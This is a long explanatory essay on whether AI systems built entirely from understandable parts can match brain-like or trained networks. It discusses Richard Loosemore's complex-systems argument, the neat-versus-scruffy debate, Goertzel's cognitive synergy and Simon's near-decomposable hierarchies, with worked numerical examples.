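# Can cleaned-up AI designs match brain-like systems, or does the last part of performance need messy mechanisms?

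## What is the disagreement?

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether people can build a highly capable mind entirely out of parts they understand. Some treat it as ordinary engineering, in which people work out what the parts of a mind do, build each one and connect them. Others suspect that minds work partly because of tangled mechanisms that no designer would choose, so a tidied version would not perform as well. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued for the second view in the 2000s on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He said that a system could be 99% understandable and still depend on an unintelligible 1%.

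A team might have a complete recording of a working mind and want to build its own version. The team understands much of the recording. One region stores memories, another compares plans with their results, and another picks between actions. But a thin web of connections among these regions fires at odd moments and has no function anyone can identify. It looks like noise or a leftover from evolution, so the team leaves it out. The original mind solves 90 out of 100 test problems, and the copy solves 70.

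The team could explain this in three ways. The web may have had an ordinary job that a few more months of study would reveal. Or it may have had no job that anyone could put into words and mattered only through its effect on everything around it. Studying the 20 lost problems would then give the team almost no hint of what to add. Or the web may have been dispensable, and the team built the other parts badly. The copy scores 70 in all three cases, so the team can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

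### Terms

A cognitive architecture is a fixed plan of the parts of a mind (memory, learning, reasoning, action) and how they connect. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, is a long-running example that is supposed to handle every task with one set of building blocks. A module is a part that people can understand, test and replace mostly on its own. A cleaned-up design is a system in which every part has a stated job that its designers understand. A messy mechanism is a part or interaction that the system's performance depends on but that has no meaning at the level people use to describe the system. If the second reading of the example is right, the web of connections is a messy mechanism.

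A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes a result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that processes images, in which early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The network develops its edge detectors during training, without anyone programming them.

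Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69; a probability of one tenth costs 2.30. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight *w* it computes how fast the loss *L* would change if *w* moved slightly, and then moves *w* a small step the other way:

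*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the step size. Developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples. The formula has no term for whether people can understand the resulting weights, and usually they can't.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. They explain that this effort is necessary because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The field is young, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the branch that looks for internal mechanisms as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws.

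A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of graduate-level science questions. Ablation means removing or disabling a part of a system to see how much its performance falls.

### Neats and scruffies

People confuse this disagreement with an older, similar one in the field. In an early printed account of the older one, *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson (1981) reported an unnamed colleague's claim that the great clashes in human affairs are between "neats", who want things orderly and predictable, and "scruffies", who take life's rough-and-tumble as it comes. In the newsgroup thread *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* by Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996), the philosopher Aaron Sloman recalled hearing Abelson's talk and thought that Abelson had credited Roger Schank, who worked on language-understanding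 programs at Yale.

In AI, the neats wanted a few principled methods, usually formal logic. *Pluralizing Logics*, a historical study of how researchers represented knowledge, describes them as aiming for soundness and completeness, meaning that a system should derive everything that follows from its premises and nothing else. The scruffies expected a working mind to need many ad hoc methods and cared first about getting programs to run. Sloman remembered the split as partly geographical. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford relied on logic and general-purpose planners, while those at MIT tended to think that clean general methods could not work without a great deal of knowledge specific to each subject.

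Abelson sided with the scruffies, partly because of what had happened in anthropology. In the 1950s anthropologists found that they could define kinship terms precisely with a few components, such as sex and generation, and they hoped to analyse the rest of culture and language the same way. Outside kinship terms and pronouns, almost nothing turned out to be so orderly. *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990) describes the same pattern in AI programs, where a rule that seems general in a toy problem needs more exceptions as the problem widens. Minsky thought that researchers had been imitating physics when they should have imitated biology, because a brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. He was equally critical of the neural-network researchers of his day, who he thought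 were trying to use as little built-in structure as possible.

A scruffy design can still be intelligible. A program with a thousand special-purpose parts is untidy, but it counts as a cleaned-up design if its builders can say what each part does. Minsky wanted many kinds of parts that make up for each other's weaknesses, and all of them could be explainable. So the worry that a cleaned-up design might fall short without messy mechanisms applies to his proposal as well as to the logicians'.

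### Four routes to a capable system

One route is to design the system cleanly and expect the clean design to work. Soar and Cyc both take this route. Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write common sense down as logical statements, such as that a daughter is a child or that people love their children. Cyc now holds more than 25 million such axioms, according to *Scientific American*'s *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025, reprinted from *Nature*). In the article, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", because so many everyday rules have exceptions. For example, some people don't love their children.

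A builder who expects the clean design to fall short can still start with it, then adjust settings or try extra mechanisms until the score rises. This works if the shortfall gives some hint about its cause. Otherwise, the builder has to guess among an enormous number of possible mechanisms.

Alternatively, the builder can copy the brain closely, including its odd parts, on the theory that evolution has already done the search for a good design. The builder can then preserve a part without understanding why it matters, but still has to decide how much detail to preserve. A brain has detail down to its molecules, and no engineer intends to copy all of it.

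The remaining route is to train a large general network and let training find whatever mechanisms lower the loss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers need to design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the process to growing something, since no human specified how the finished network should perform a task.

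Today's strongest systems come from this last route. Most are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of their input. But few rely on it alone, since developers usually wrap the trained model in a harness, designed software that manages its memory, tools and steps. The leading chess program, Stockfish, also pairs a neural network with a conventional tree of possible moves, according to Scientific American.

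Experts also disagree about how far training alone will go. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks by themselves would reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought that systems with that level of intelligence would need many hand-specified symbols and rules. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, replied that adding a hand-crafted element was "probably a mistake". The poll measured expectations, which are separate from the record of how learned systems have performed against designed ones. It also predates the current generation of models.

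### Where the disorder lies

People who argue about whether minds are messy are often talking about different things. Some may mean the basic mechanism, which consists of the wiring plan and the rule for changing connections. Others may mean the knowledge a system has learned from experience and stored in its connections, or the engineering tricks its builders used. A system can be orderly in one of these respects and messy in another.

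*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which people often cite on the side of messiness, pairs messy knowledge with a simple mechanism. Sutton writes that the contents of minds, meaning what they know about space, objects, other agents and so on, are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advises researchers to stop building such contents in by hand and to build in only general methods, search and learning, that can capture the complexity. Someone who thinks the brain's mechanism is itself irreducibly odd could accept everything Sutton writes about contents and still reject his advice, because a simple learning method might lack whatever the odd mechanism contributes. Loosemore's claim is about mechanism, so quoting Sutton does not support it.

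Sloman noticed a version of this in the networks of the 1980s, which rested on neat mathematics but behaved in ways he called "scruffy". He also argued, plausibly, that knowledge must become disorderly even in a mind that starts out clean and has no messy mechanisms. A mind that has to act quickly stores the results of its reasoning to avoid repeating the work. Some of those results are wrong, because it sees only part of a changing world. By the time it discovers a mistake, it has stored conclusions drawn from that mistake throughout its memory, and tracking down every one would take too long for any brain that isn't infinitely fast. It corrects the ones that cause trouble and leaves the rest, so the disorder grows with age.

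Engineering tricks are another kind of disorder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers filtering and de-duplicating their training data, then alternating between further training techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. Much of this is trial and error, but the disorder is in how people arrive at a network. A network found this way could in principle compute something quite orderly.

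Training blurs the line between mechanism and knowledge, because a network's weights hold procedures as well as facts. A few pages of tidy training code can therefore produce a network full of messy mechanisms or clean ones, and you can't tell which by reading the code. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about linguistics and language models, describes language as messy and fuzzy in both human brains and models, and suggests that interpretability is unlikely to give clean answers about which algorithms are the real ones in either.

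### The performance gap

The evidence ought to measure the performance gap, which is the difference in score between a system and its cleaned-up version on the same measure. In the example at the start, the gap is 90 − 70 = 20 problems. The gap has no fixed relation to how much the team left out. Leaving out one percent of a mechanism might leave the score unchanged or eliminate nearly all of it.

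The same gap can also look trivial or severe depending on how researchers report it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a language model has a loss of 2.0 and a more readable version of it has a loss of 2.5. Guessing at random among 50,000 words would give a loss of about 10.8. The readable version keeps (10.8 − 2.5) / (10.8 − 2.0), or about 94%, of the original's advantage over guessing. It also assigns the correct next word about 39% less probability than the original does, on (geometric) average. Both figures are accurate, but reporting only the first will make the readable version sound better than it may be in use.

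The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many benchmarks are outdated or narrow, and that models have sometimes trained on the test questions. If two systems both score near the maximum, their scores will be almost the same however much their abilities differ.

The comparison must also hold resources fixed. Jiayuan Mao, who builds robots that combine networks with symbolic rules, told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on a task about how objects in a scene relate to one another. Her combined system needs a tenth as many, and with a hundredth it still reaches 92%. At 70,000 examples, the partly designed system would be ahead, while at 700,000 there might be little difference. A partly designed system can therefore outperform a pure network, and which one performs better can depend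 on the training budget.

Ablation is the easiest way to produce a performance gap, but it only measures how much one system relies on one part. When researchers disable a part of a working system, the remaining parts are still tuned to its presence, so the damage may be greater than if the system had never had that part. The damage may also be smaller, if something else takes over the job. To support the claim that no cleaned-up version would work, researchers would need a gap that remains after capable people have tried hard to close it with other designs, and even then someone might later find a better design.

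## Is there a good argument that no cleaned-up version would work?

Loosemore had no measured performance gap to cite, because nobody in the 2000s had a working mind in software to clean up and retest. He argued instead from other kinds of system, in which people know every rule the parts follow but still can't work out what the whole will do. He thought that if minds are like that, AI researchers have been designing them backwards. His argument shows that a cleaned-up design might fail for this reason, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that one probably would.

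### Rules and patterns

Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, asked readers of SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology, to picture a system of many simple elements that exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically. Others lock into one state soon after they start. A few produce orderly patterns across the whole system, and he reserved the name "Complex Systems" for these. Nobody seems able to derive their patterns mathematically from the rules the elements follow. He later called this the global-local disconnect.

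Loosemore's example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules give rise to gliders, five-cell shapes that move diagonally across the grid, and to glider guns, which produce one glider after another. Loosemore was sure that no equations exist that could derive a description of every such form from the rules.

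The rules of Conway's Game of Life determine what happens, and anyone can find gliders by running the game, but people lack a shortcut for predicting them from the rules. On the AGI list in October 2007, Loosemore said he cared about the shortcut because designers need it to work backwards from the behavior they want. Newton suspected that gravity weakens with the square of distance, and he could prove that such a force produces elliptical orbits. The link was short enough for him to reason from force to orbit and from orbit to force. If the orbits had instead had some bizarre shape, produced by five million kinds of particle, and people could calculate it only by simulating all of them, Newton would never have thought of the right law to test. Loosemore then asked whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted and worked back to the rules. An AI designer has the same task,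 since she knows that she wants reasoning and learning and has to find parts that produce them.

HighLife, a variant of Life, illustrates the difficulty. In HighLife, a dead cell also comes alive when it has exactly six live neighbours. The game contains a small pattern that copies itself, and nobody knows of one that small in Life. Someone who started with Life and wanted such a pattern could think about copying for years without arriving at the six-neighbour rule.

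But she could find it quickly by trial. A rule in this family specifies what happens to a dead cell and to a live cell for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8. That makes 18 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible games, and only 18 of them differ from Life in a single entry. Lacking a formula prevents someone from finding the right rule only when there are too many candidates to try.

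Loosemore published the argument in "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology", in the proceedings of a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence, and returned to the subject in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013). He argued that if minds show a global-local disconnect, the usual way of designing AI will fail, because designers choose each part for its sensible-looking role and expect the right overall behaviour to follow. He called this the complex systems problem. The workshop paper recommended systematic experiments on how the parts of a system affect its performance.

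He wanted these experiments done on a large scale. In a passage preserved in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005), he imagined software that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer produce 100 different cognitive designs, give them all the same data, compare their internal workings and move on to another 100 the next week. His correspondent replied that people can't invent designs that fast. That objection is fair if people do the inventing, but a computer can also generate the candidates, as it does when it trains a network.

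### The concept-builders

Around 2008, after years of what he considered misreadings, Loosemore gave the AGI mailing list a made-up example. He imagined that evolution, while improving simple nervous systems, happened to produce what he called concept-builder units. These units constantly compete with one another, and most are inactive at any moment. Some create new units, and some become fixed on a small cluster of their neighbours.

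People who looked inside this system would see a lot of order. One unit would seem to stand for chairs, another for desperation, and the birth of a new unit would look like two concepts combining into a third. Engineers might then build a tidier version, in which every unit has an exact meaning and new units form by a clear procedure, and think they had removed some noise and waste. But in Loosemore's story the original worked because of the fighting, somewhat as an ecology stays in balance without any species trying to balance it. Removing some of the mechanisms involved, he wrote, would make the system's intelligence "drop like a stone".

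He didn't think a real mind had to be as wild as an ecology. He thought it could be 99% understandable, with 1% that appears to serve no purpose. In a blog comment in March 2008, he had suggested that the remainder might be a few mechanisms that maintain parameters with no meaning at the level of thoughts and concepts, and that hold the rest of the mind together.

Loosemore said engineers couldn't finish the tidy version first and look for the missing 1% afterwards, because what they want the missing mechanisms to do bears no relation to what those mechanisms look like. They would in effect be searching through all possible mechanisms with nothing to guide them. There may even be nothing they could add to their particular design that would bring it up to the original's level. Perhaps every system that matches human intelligence contains some mechanisms whose form is unrelated to their function,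 in which case no cleaned-up version would work.

The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In some systems of interacting parts, the overall order doesn't follow from the parts' rules in any way that people can work out.
2. Minds have the kind of parts that tend to produce such systems.
3. A mind may therefore depend on mechanisms that mean nothing at the level at which people describe it.
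4. People who design a mind by function will leave those mechanisms out, and their system's failures won't tell them what to add.
5. They should therefore start from the one design that they know works, the human one.

Loosemore offered builders three options, which match the routes described earlier except that they leave out training a large general network. The first was to build the tidy version and hope it worked. He said many AI researchers had been doing this, and if he was right, it would never work. The second was to build the tidy version and then search for the messy mechanisms it lacked, which could take a computer the size of a planet and as long as evolution needed. He put Ben Goertzel, who was then building an AI system called Novamente, in this second group. The remaining option was to stay as close as possible to human cognition and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

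Loosemore never concluded that AI was impossible, but Landgrebe and Smith conclude in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that machines can't match human intelligence. They argue that the brain is a complex system and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that runs on a computer. Their argument would rule out Loosemore's plan as well as everyone else's.

His claim about the missing 1% goes further than his examples. He wrote that people would never be able to explain why the odd mechanisms work. The Game of Life supports only the weaker claim that people may be unable to foresee such mechanisms. Nobody derived the glider gun from the rules, but anyone who has one can understand it by stepping through it and watching which collision releases each glider. If researchers found the 1% in a working brain and could trace what it did, they could state its function, and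 a design that included it would count as cleaned-up.

The Game of Life also can't be divided into a clean 99% and a messy remainder, because all its patterns come from the same rules in the same way. Loosemore proposed a mostly sensible system with a small, vital, senseless remainder because it seemed to him less drastic than total disorder, and it may well be. But none of the systems he drew on has that structure.

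### From cellular automata to minds

The 2005 post was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on how to build AI that would reliably be good for people. Yudkowsky had asked for one piece of technical understanding from "chaos theory" that would help someone predict a specific observable outcome better than chance. Loosemore replied that chaos theory was the wrong field and explained complex systems instead, but he didn't supply a prediction. The closest he came was to say that an AI built from Bayesian parts, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, might work well with a few well-organised pieces of knowledge but gradually seize up as its knowledge grew. He didn't say how much knowledge that would take, but he compared the problem to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit well enough over a small area.

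Loosemore's warning could be correct without being precise, but Yudkowsky had a practical reason to ask for precision. He said he had to decide where to spend limited study time and was quite open to finding out that he should have studied complexity theory. A designer who accepts the warning still doesn't know which of two designs is more likely to seize up.

They also disagreed about what Bayesian theory is for. Loosemore accused its enthusiasts of mistaking a description of a system for the mechanism inside it, as ancient astronomers did when they kept adding circles to fit the planets' motions. Yudkowsky answered that he used the theory to measure how powerful an intelligence is. Engineers need to know how to measure lift before they can build an aeroplane, but the measurement isn't a plan for the aeroplane. This answers the charge against the theory, but not against someone who builds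 a mind from Bayesian parts because its reasoning as a whole should be Bayesian.

Yudkowsky weakened his position by adding that, given infinite computing power, a Bayesian system could reproduce any subtlety of intelligence Loosemore named. Loosemore replied that infinitely many circles would have fitted the planets' motions too. He was right, because what an infinite computer could do is very weak evidence of which parts a finite mind needs.

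A year later, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) tried to turn the general warning into a probability. He imagined a complexity researcher who has studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and has never seen one whose overall behaviour resembles its local mechanisms. He argued that a mind that reasoned in a Bayesian way as a whole because its parts did would be a "freak" among complex systems, so people shouldn't bet on one.

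The problem is how Loosemore picked his sample. He defined complex systems as the ones whose order people can't derive from the parts, so every member of the class has that property by definition. This excludes systems in which the whole does follow from the parts, such as bridges and payroll software. It also excludes some Bayesian systems. If the variables in a problem are linked in a branching tree, with no loops, parts that each do a small probability calculation and pass the result to their neighbours will together produce exactly the right probabilities for the whole network.

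Loosemore responded to examples like that by saying that the Bayesian core might well be predictable, but a mind also has to form its own concepts and connect them to the world, and he expected the complexity to arise in that process. He challenged his opponents to show him a system that invented increasingly abstract concepts, far from its original programming, without mechanisms of the suspicious kind. The challenge is reasonable, and nobody could meet it in 2006, but that doesn't show that his explanation for why no such system existed is right. He conceded in a postscript that a Bayesian mind might turn out not to be complex, which he said would be "extraordinarily interesting".

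By 2008 Loosemore was identifying the suspicious systems by their mechanisms, which avoids the circularity. He listed four features: the parts store information about what happened to them, they change over time, they have individual identities that affect their interactions, and they respond in strongly nonlinear ways (doubling the input doesn't double the output). He claimed that nobody understood any system whose parts interacted in all four ways. A critic on the AGI list replied that Google's computing infrastructure arguably had all four features and worked roughly as its engineers intended. By the critic's account, Loosemore then narrowed his claim to powerful AI systems, without saying at what scale the problem begins.

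The Google example doesn't quite settle the matter, because engineers who build a search engine work hard to limit which parts can affect which others, so the four features may all be present but rarely combine. The important factor seems to be how freely the parts interact, and Loosemore gave no way to measure that. Goertzel, who agreed with Loosemore about a good deal, also doubted the inference from automata to minds. In a message about similar claims by Stephen Wolfram, who had built a general theory of science on cellular automata, Goertzel argued that the patterns such simple systems compute easily aren't the ones that a mind with many different components computes easily.

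The most careful reply came in March 2008 from a blogger who had read the workshop paper. He accepted that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. He thought AI would be like this for an ordinary reason. If people could predict from a program's rules which plan its search would find, they wouldn't need the program. So even a perfectly logical design has a disconnect between its rules and its behavior, and that disconnect is not an argument against logical design.

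Someone can write a program that searches for a new prime number and prove that whatever it prints will be prime, without knowing which number it will print. Designers often need to know only that the output will be of the right kind.

The blogger conceded part of Loosemore's argument. Hard problems force programmers to use approximations, and good approximations often don't follow from the statement of the problem. General intelligence would involve approximation at every step, so he thought the experimental approach might have to take the lead.

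A commenter on the blog was more dismissive, noting that computer scientists have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no general method predicts what programs will do. Programmers can sometimes prove a subroutine correct but can't do it for whole systems, and they write useful software anyway. The commenter saw no reason why AI software should be different.

Part of the explanation is that programmers write programs they can follow and then test them, rather than picking at random from all possible programs. Cleaned-up designs have worked even in the Game of Life, Loosemore's favourite example of a system that defeats analysis. Hobbyists have built working computers in it that use streams of gliders as signals. They can't predict everything that Life will do, so they use only a few patterns whose collisions they have checked, and they leave enough empty space around them.

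Loosemore replied to the blogger in the comments that he had never argued from the difficulty of planning or from unprovable programs. His evidence was that systems with "tangled and nonlinear" mechanisms tend to show order that nobody can analyse, and that every serious proposal for an intelligent system contains such mechanisms once its designers say how it will learn and develop. The reply separates his argument from the one about unpredictable programs, but it leaves open whether these mechanisms are essential to a mind or whether builders could keep them under control, as people who build computers in the Game of Life do. Possibly no mind exists among the well-behaved systems that programmers prefer, but Loosemore's examples can't settle this because none of them is a mind.

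### Designing the parts to fit together

Goertzel disagreed with Loosemore more narrowly, since he accepted that minds are complex. In *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, Goertzel (2006) conjectured that the messiness of evolution doesn't account for all of this complexity, because any system that has to do advanced thinking with limited computing power will need many mechanisms with overlapping purposes. He also agreed that it's very difficult to build low-level mechanisms that produce the high-level behaviour a designer wants.

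He drew a different lesson from this. He thought designers usually go wrong by using one favourite mechanism for everything, or by drawing a diagram of a mind and putting a vaguely suitable algorithm in each box. Parts chosen that way are unlikely to work together. The designer has to shape and tune every part for its place in the whole, with the behaviour that should emerge from their interaction already in mind. He tried to do this with Novamente, and admitted that it meant nobody could develop one component without considering all the others.

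A mind like this would be complex but still cleaned-up. Its overall behaviour would emerge from cooperation among its parts, but each part would have a job that its designers could state. The concept-builder story leaves out this possibility, because its order comes from a conflict with no stated purpose. Loosemore needs a reason beyond complexity to think that minds also depend on purposeless interactions.

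A weakness in Goertzel's position was that he had explained how designers might succeed but had no success to show. He hypothesized that a sense of self and a moving focus of attention would emerge in Novamente, but he hadn't yet seen either in experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel came closest to agreement in 2011, in the comments under a blog post. In that post, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggested that general intelligence depends sensitively on the details of a system's construction, and called such properties "tricky". Loosemore said that this was his global-local disconnect under a better name, and that he expected to find it inside the modules as well as between them. Goertzel agreed that most of his own modules had some trickiness, but he still thought that careful and creative analysis could produce a design that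 works, after which people and software would tune its settings by experiment. They now disagreed only about how far analysis can get before the tuning starts, and neither had a way to measure that.

### Arguing from risk

Loosemore insisted that his argument was about risk. He claimed only that all intelligent systems might be complex in his sense, and that the consequences of ignoring the problem would be so bad that researchers should assume the worst. He added that nobody would ever be able to calculate the exact risk, so researchers would have to decide without knowing it.

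"Assume the worst" doesn't follow from that, because copying the brain might fail too. Let *p* be the probability that the complex systems problem is real and dooms clean designs. Let *a* be the chance that a clean design succeeds if the problem isn't real, and *b* the chance that copying the brain succeeds. The clean route then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*a*, and copying is the better bet only if

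*b* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *b*/*a*

With made-up values of 0.4 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, *p* would have to be above 0.75. If copying had the same chance as clean design, any risk at all would be enough to favor copying. Loosemore's conclusion therefore depends on how promising copying is, which his argument about risk leaves out. A field also doesn't have to choose one approach, since some people can copy brains while others design.

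What he said about evidence is harder to accept. He held that fifty years of disappointment in AI were exactly what his theory would lead you to expect. He also held that if the theory were true, researchers would never come across clear evidence for it, because they could always put their difficulties down to not having worked on the problem long enough. If he was right about the second point, the first is worth very little. The way to compare his theory with the dull alternative, that AI is simply hard, is to multiply the odds you gave it beforehand by

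P(disappointment | minds are complex in his sense) / P(disappointment | AI is simply hard)

If both theories lead you to expect decades of disappointment, this ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely move.

The claim that no cleaned-up version would work can still be meaningful, because a single cleaned-up system that performed as well as a person across the board would refute it. Claims that something doesn't exist are often hard to establish by searching, though one example would disprove them.

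Loosemore was probably too pessimistic about the other direction as well. In 2008, nobody had a capable system that people hadn't designed part by part. Trained networks now let researchers try to tidy such a system, see what breaks, and test whether an intelligible substitute fixes it. Repeated failure by skilled people would support his view but never prove it.

He also predicted that if AI researchers carried on as they were, they would make small advances in specific areas, never quite combine them, and never get far with general learning. AI systems have since become far more general, which seems to weaken his prediction. But they did so mostly through training, and the people who train networks don't choose the internal parts by function, so this does little to support the kind of design he was attacking. It does count against his list of options, because the most successful method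 so far is neither a tidy design nor a close copy of human cognition.

### Why would a copy of the brain do any better?

If leaving out 1% of a mind can ruin it, an approximate copy of the brain ought to be at risk of failing too, because every copy leaves something out. Loosemore answered this objection in the 2011 exchange under Goertzel and Wigmore's post.

Loosemore described two spaces. A point *x* in the first is a complete choice of mechanisms, and a point *B*(*x*) in the second is the behaviour of a system built that way. Suppose a team has built *x*, which works badly, and wants the slightly better behaviour *B*(*y*). The two behaviours are close together, but the designs *x* and *y* may be very far apart. The team adjusts one setting after another, but the results change erratically and nobody can see why progress has stopped. Loosemore called this a "You Can't Get There From Here"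 trap and expected such traps to be common.

He argued that evolution had found, by trial and error, a region where the relation between mechanism and behaviour is relatively smooth, and that the human brain lies in it. Builders who stay close to the human design can take advantage of this. Their copy will have errors, but they should be able to improve it by small adjustments without getting stuck. Goertzel told him that this was the clearest explanation of the complex systems problem he had seen from him.

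Brains can probably tolerate many small changes to their design. Evolution works by small changes to animals that already function, so it could hardly have produced the brain if nearly every small change along the way had been disastrous. People's brains also differ a good deal in size and wiring, yet almost everyone manages language and planning.

But Loosemore needs the region to be smooth for the changes engineers make, which differ from the changes evolution tried. A mutation may slightly alter how a neuron grows, while an engineer replaces the neuron with a line of code, or a million neurons with a formula that fits some reaction times. A design that tolerates the first kind of change may not tolerate the second, and it isn't obvious what being "close" to the human design means when the changes are so different.

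The smooth region is also in tension with the argument about concept-builders. That argument says an evolved mind collapses when someone removes a few odd mechanisms, while the smooth region implies that evolved minds still work after being changed. Both could be true if a mind can handle changes to the settings of its mechanisms but not the loss of a mechanism. Then a copy has to include every mechanism that matters, even if the settings are rough. If the region is smooth for removals as well, someone with a good copy could simplify it a little at a time, checking its performance at each step, and might end up with something fairly clean.

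Loosemore planned to start from an "overwhelming amount of cognitive psychology" and some strategies for turning it into mechanisms. But psychologists mostly describe minds in terms such as memories, concepts and attention, and the missing 1% supposedly has no meaning at that level. A copy made from psychology would probably leave out the same mechanisms as the tidy design, unless their effects show up in experiments in a form the builder can recognise.

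## Why might performance not split into separate parts?

Loosemore's argument works only if the parts of a mind don't each add a separate share to its performance. If they did, a team that left one part out would lose only that part's share, and the problems the copy failed at would be a decent clue to what was missing. Many systems are at least roughly like this. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a general reason to expect complex systems to divide into parts.

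### The case for parts

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often phone, and when a watchmaker stops to answer, whatever he is assembling falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in a single run of 1,000 parts, so he can lose nearly a whole watch to one call. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only the unfinished piece he is working on.

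Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call while either man is adding a part. Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call about 4 times in 100,000. If *p* is the chance of a call at each step, the average number of parts someone has to add before completing an unbroken run of *n* is

[(1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1] / *p*

For Tempus this comes to about 2.3 million additions. Hora needs 111 runs of ten parts (100 small subassemblies, 10 larger ones and the watch), which take about 10.6 additions each, or 1,174 in total. Adding one part a minute without sleep, Hora finishes a watch in 20 hours and Tempus in nearly four and a half years, so Hora is about 2,000 times faster. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000, because he counted five parts per attempt for Hora, when most of Hora's attempts run to the full ten.

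Hora is faster only because phone calls interrupt the work. If the chance of a call during each addition is 1 in 10,000, Tempus needs about 1,052 additions per watch and Hora about 1,111, so Tempus is slightly faster. Joining subassemblies adds 110 steps to every watch, which is more work than the subassemblies save when calls are so rare.

Simon thought that a complex form can evolve quickly if it consists of simpler forms that are already stable, so most complex systems in nature should be hierarchies of subsystems. He added that interactions are usually strong within each subsystem and weak between subsystems, and he called such systems nearly decomposable.

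His example was a well-insulated building. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Someone predicting a room's temperature over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. To predict it over the next day, she needs the other rooms' average temperatures, but not the temperature of each cubicle. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* for each degree of difference. The building is nearly decomposable if she can group the cubicles so that *r*ᵢⱼ is below some small number ε whenever *i* and *j* are in different groups.

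Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this property. He also raised the possibility that systems without it are too hard for people to remember or calculate, so hierarchies seem common partly because people can understand them. He thought evolution was at least half the explanation and left the rest open.

The watchmaker story is about how a system gets built, though, and doesn't settle how the finished system performs. Hora's watch stops if someone takes out one gear, just as Tempus's does, and a tenth of a watch can't tell time at all. A designer could likewise build a mind from tidy modules and find that it does nothing useful until nearly all of them are in place.

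### Averages, products and locks

Suppose a system has ten parts, each working at 90% of its ideal quality. If overall performance is the average of the parts, the system works at 90%. If each part works on the output of the one before, so that the qualities multiply, it works at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Leaving out one part, so that its quality counts as zero, lowers the average to 81% and the product to zero.

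If the parts' scores multiply, a team can still improve the parts one at a time and see progress at every step, as long as no part is at zero. Raising one part from 90% to 100% multiplies the total score by 1.11, whatever the state of the other nine. Multiplication therefore supports Loosemore's argument less than it may seem to. Designers face a more serious problem when the value of one part depends on which others are present.

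Simon also gave the example of a safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar trying them blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. A team whose copy of a mind scores 70 instead of 90 is similarly looking for changes that each raise the score. Loosemore claims that getting one of the missing mechanisms right would not raise the score by itself. How hard the search would then be depends on how many such mechanisms there are. If two of the dials didn't click, the burglar would need about 5,000 tries, and if all ten didn't, the search would be hopeless.

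Goertzel and Wigmore thought general intelligence might be a little like the lock. They imagined a mind with ten critical components that would be badly impaired with only eight of them and could do hardly anything with six or seven. This roughly fits a rule that each missing component halves the score, which gives 25% of full performance with eight components and about 6% with six. They attributed this to cognitive synergy, which Goertzel later tried to define mathematically in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). In this theory, a mind has several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning, and these processes help each other when one gets stuck. For example, a reasoning process with too many possible inferences might use memories of similar situations to pick a few, so it would work less well without those memories.

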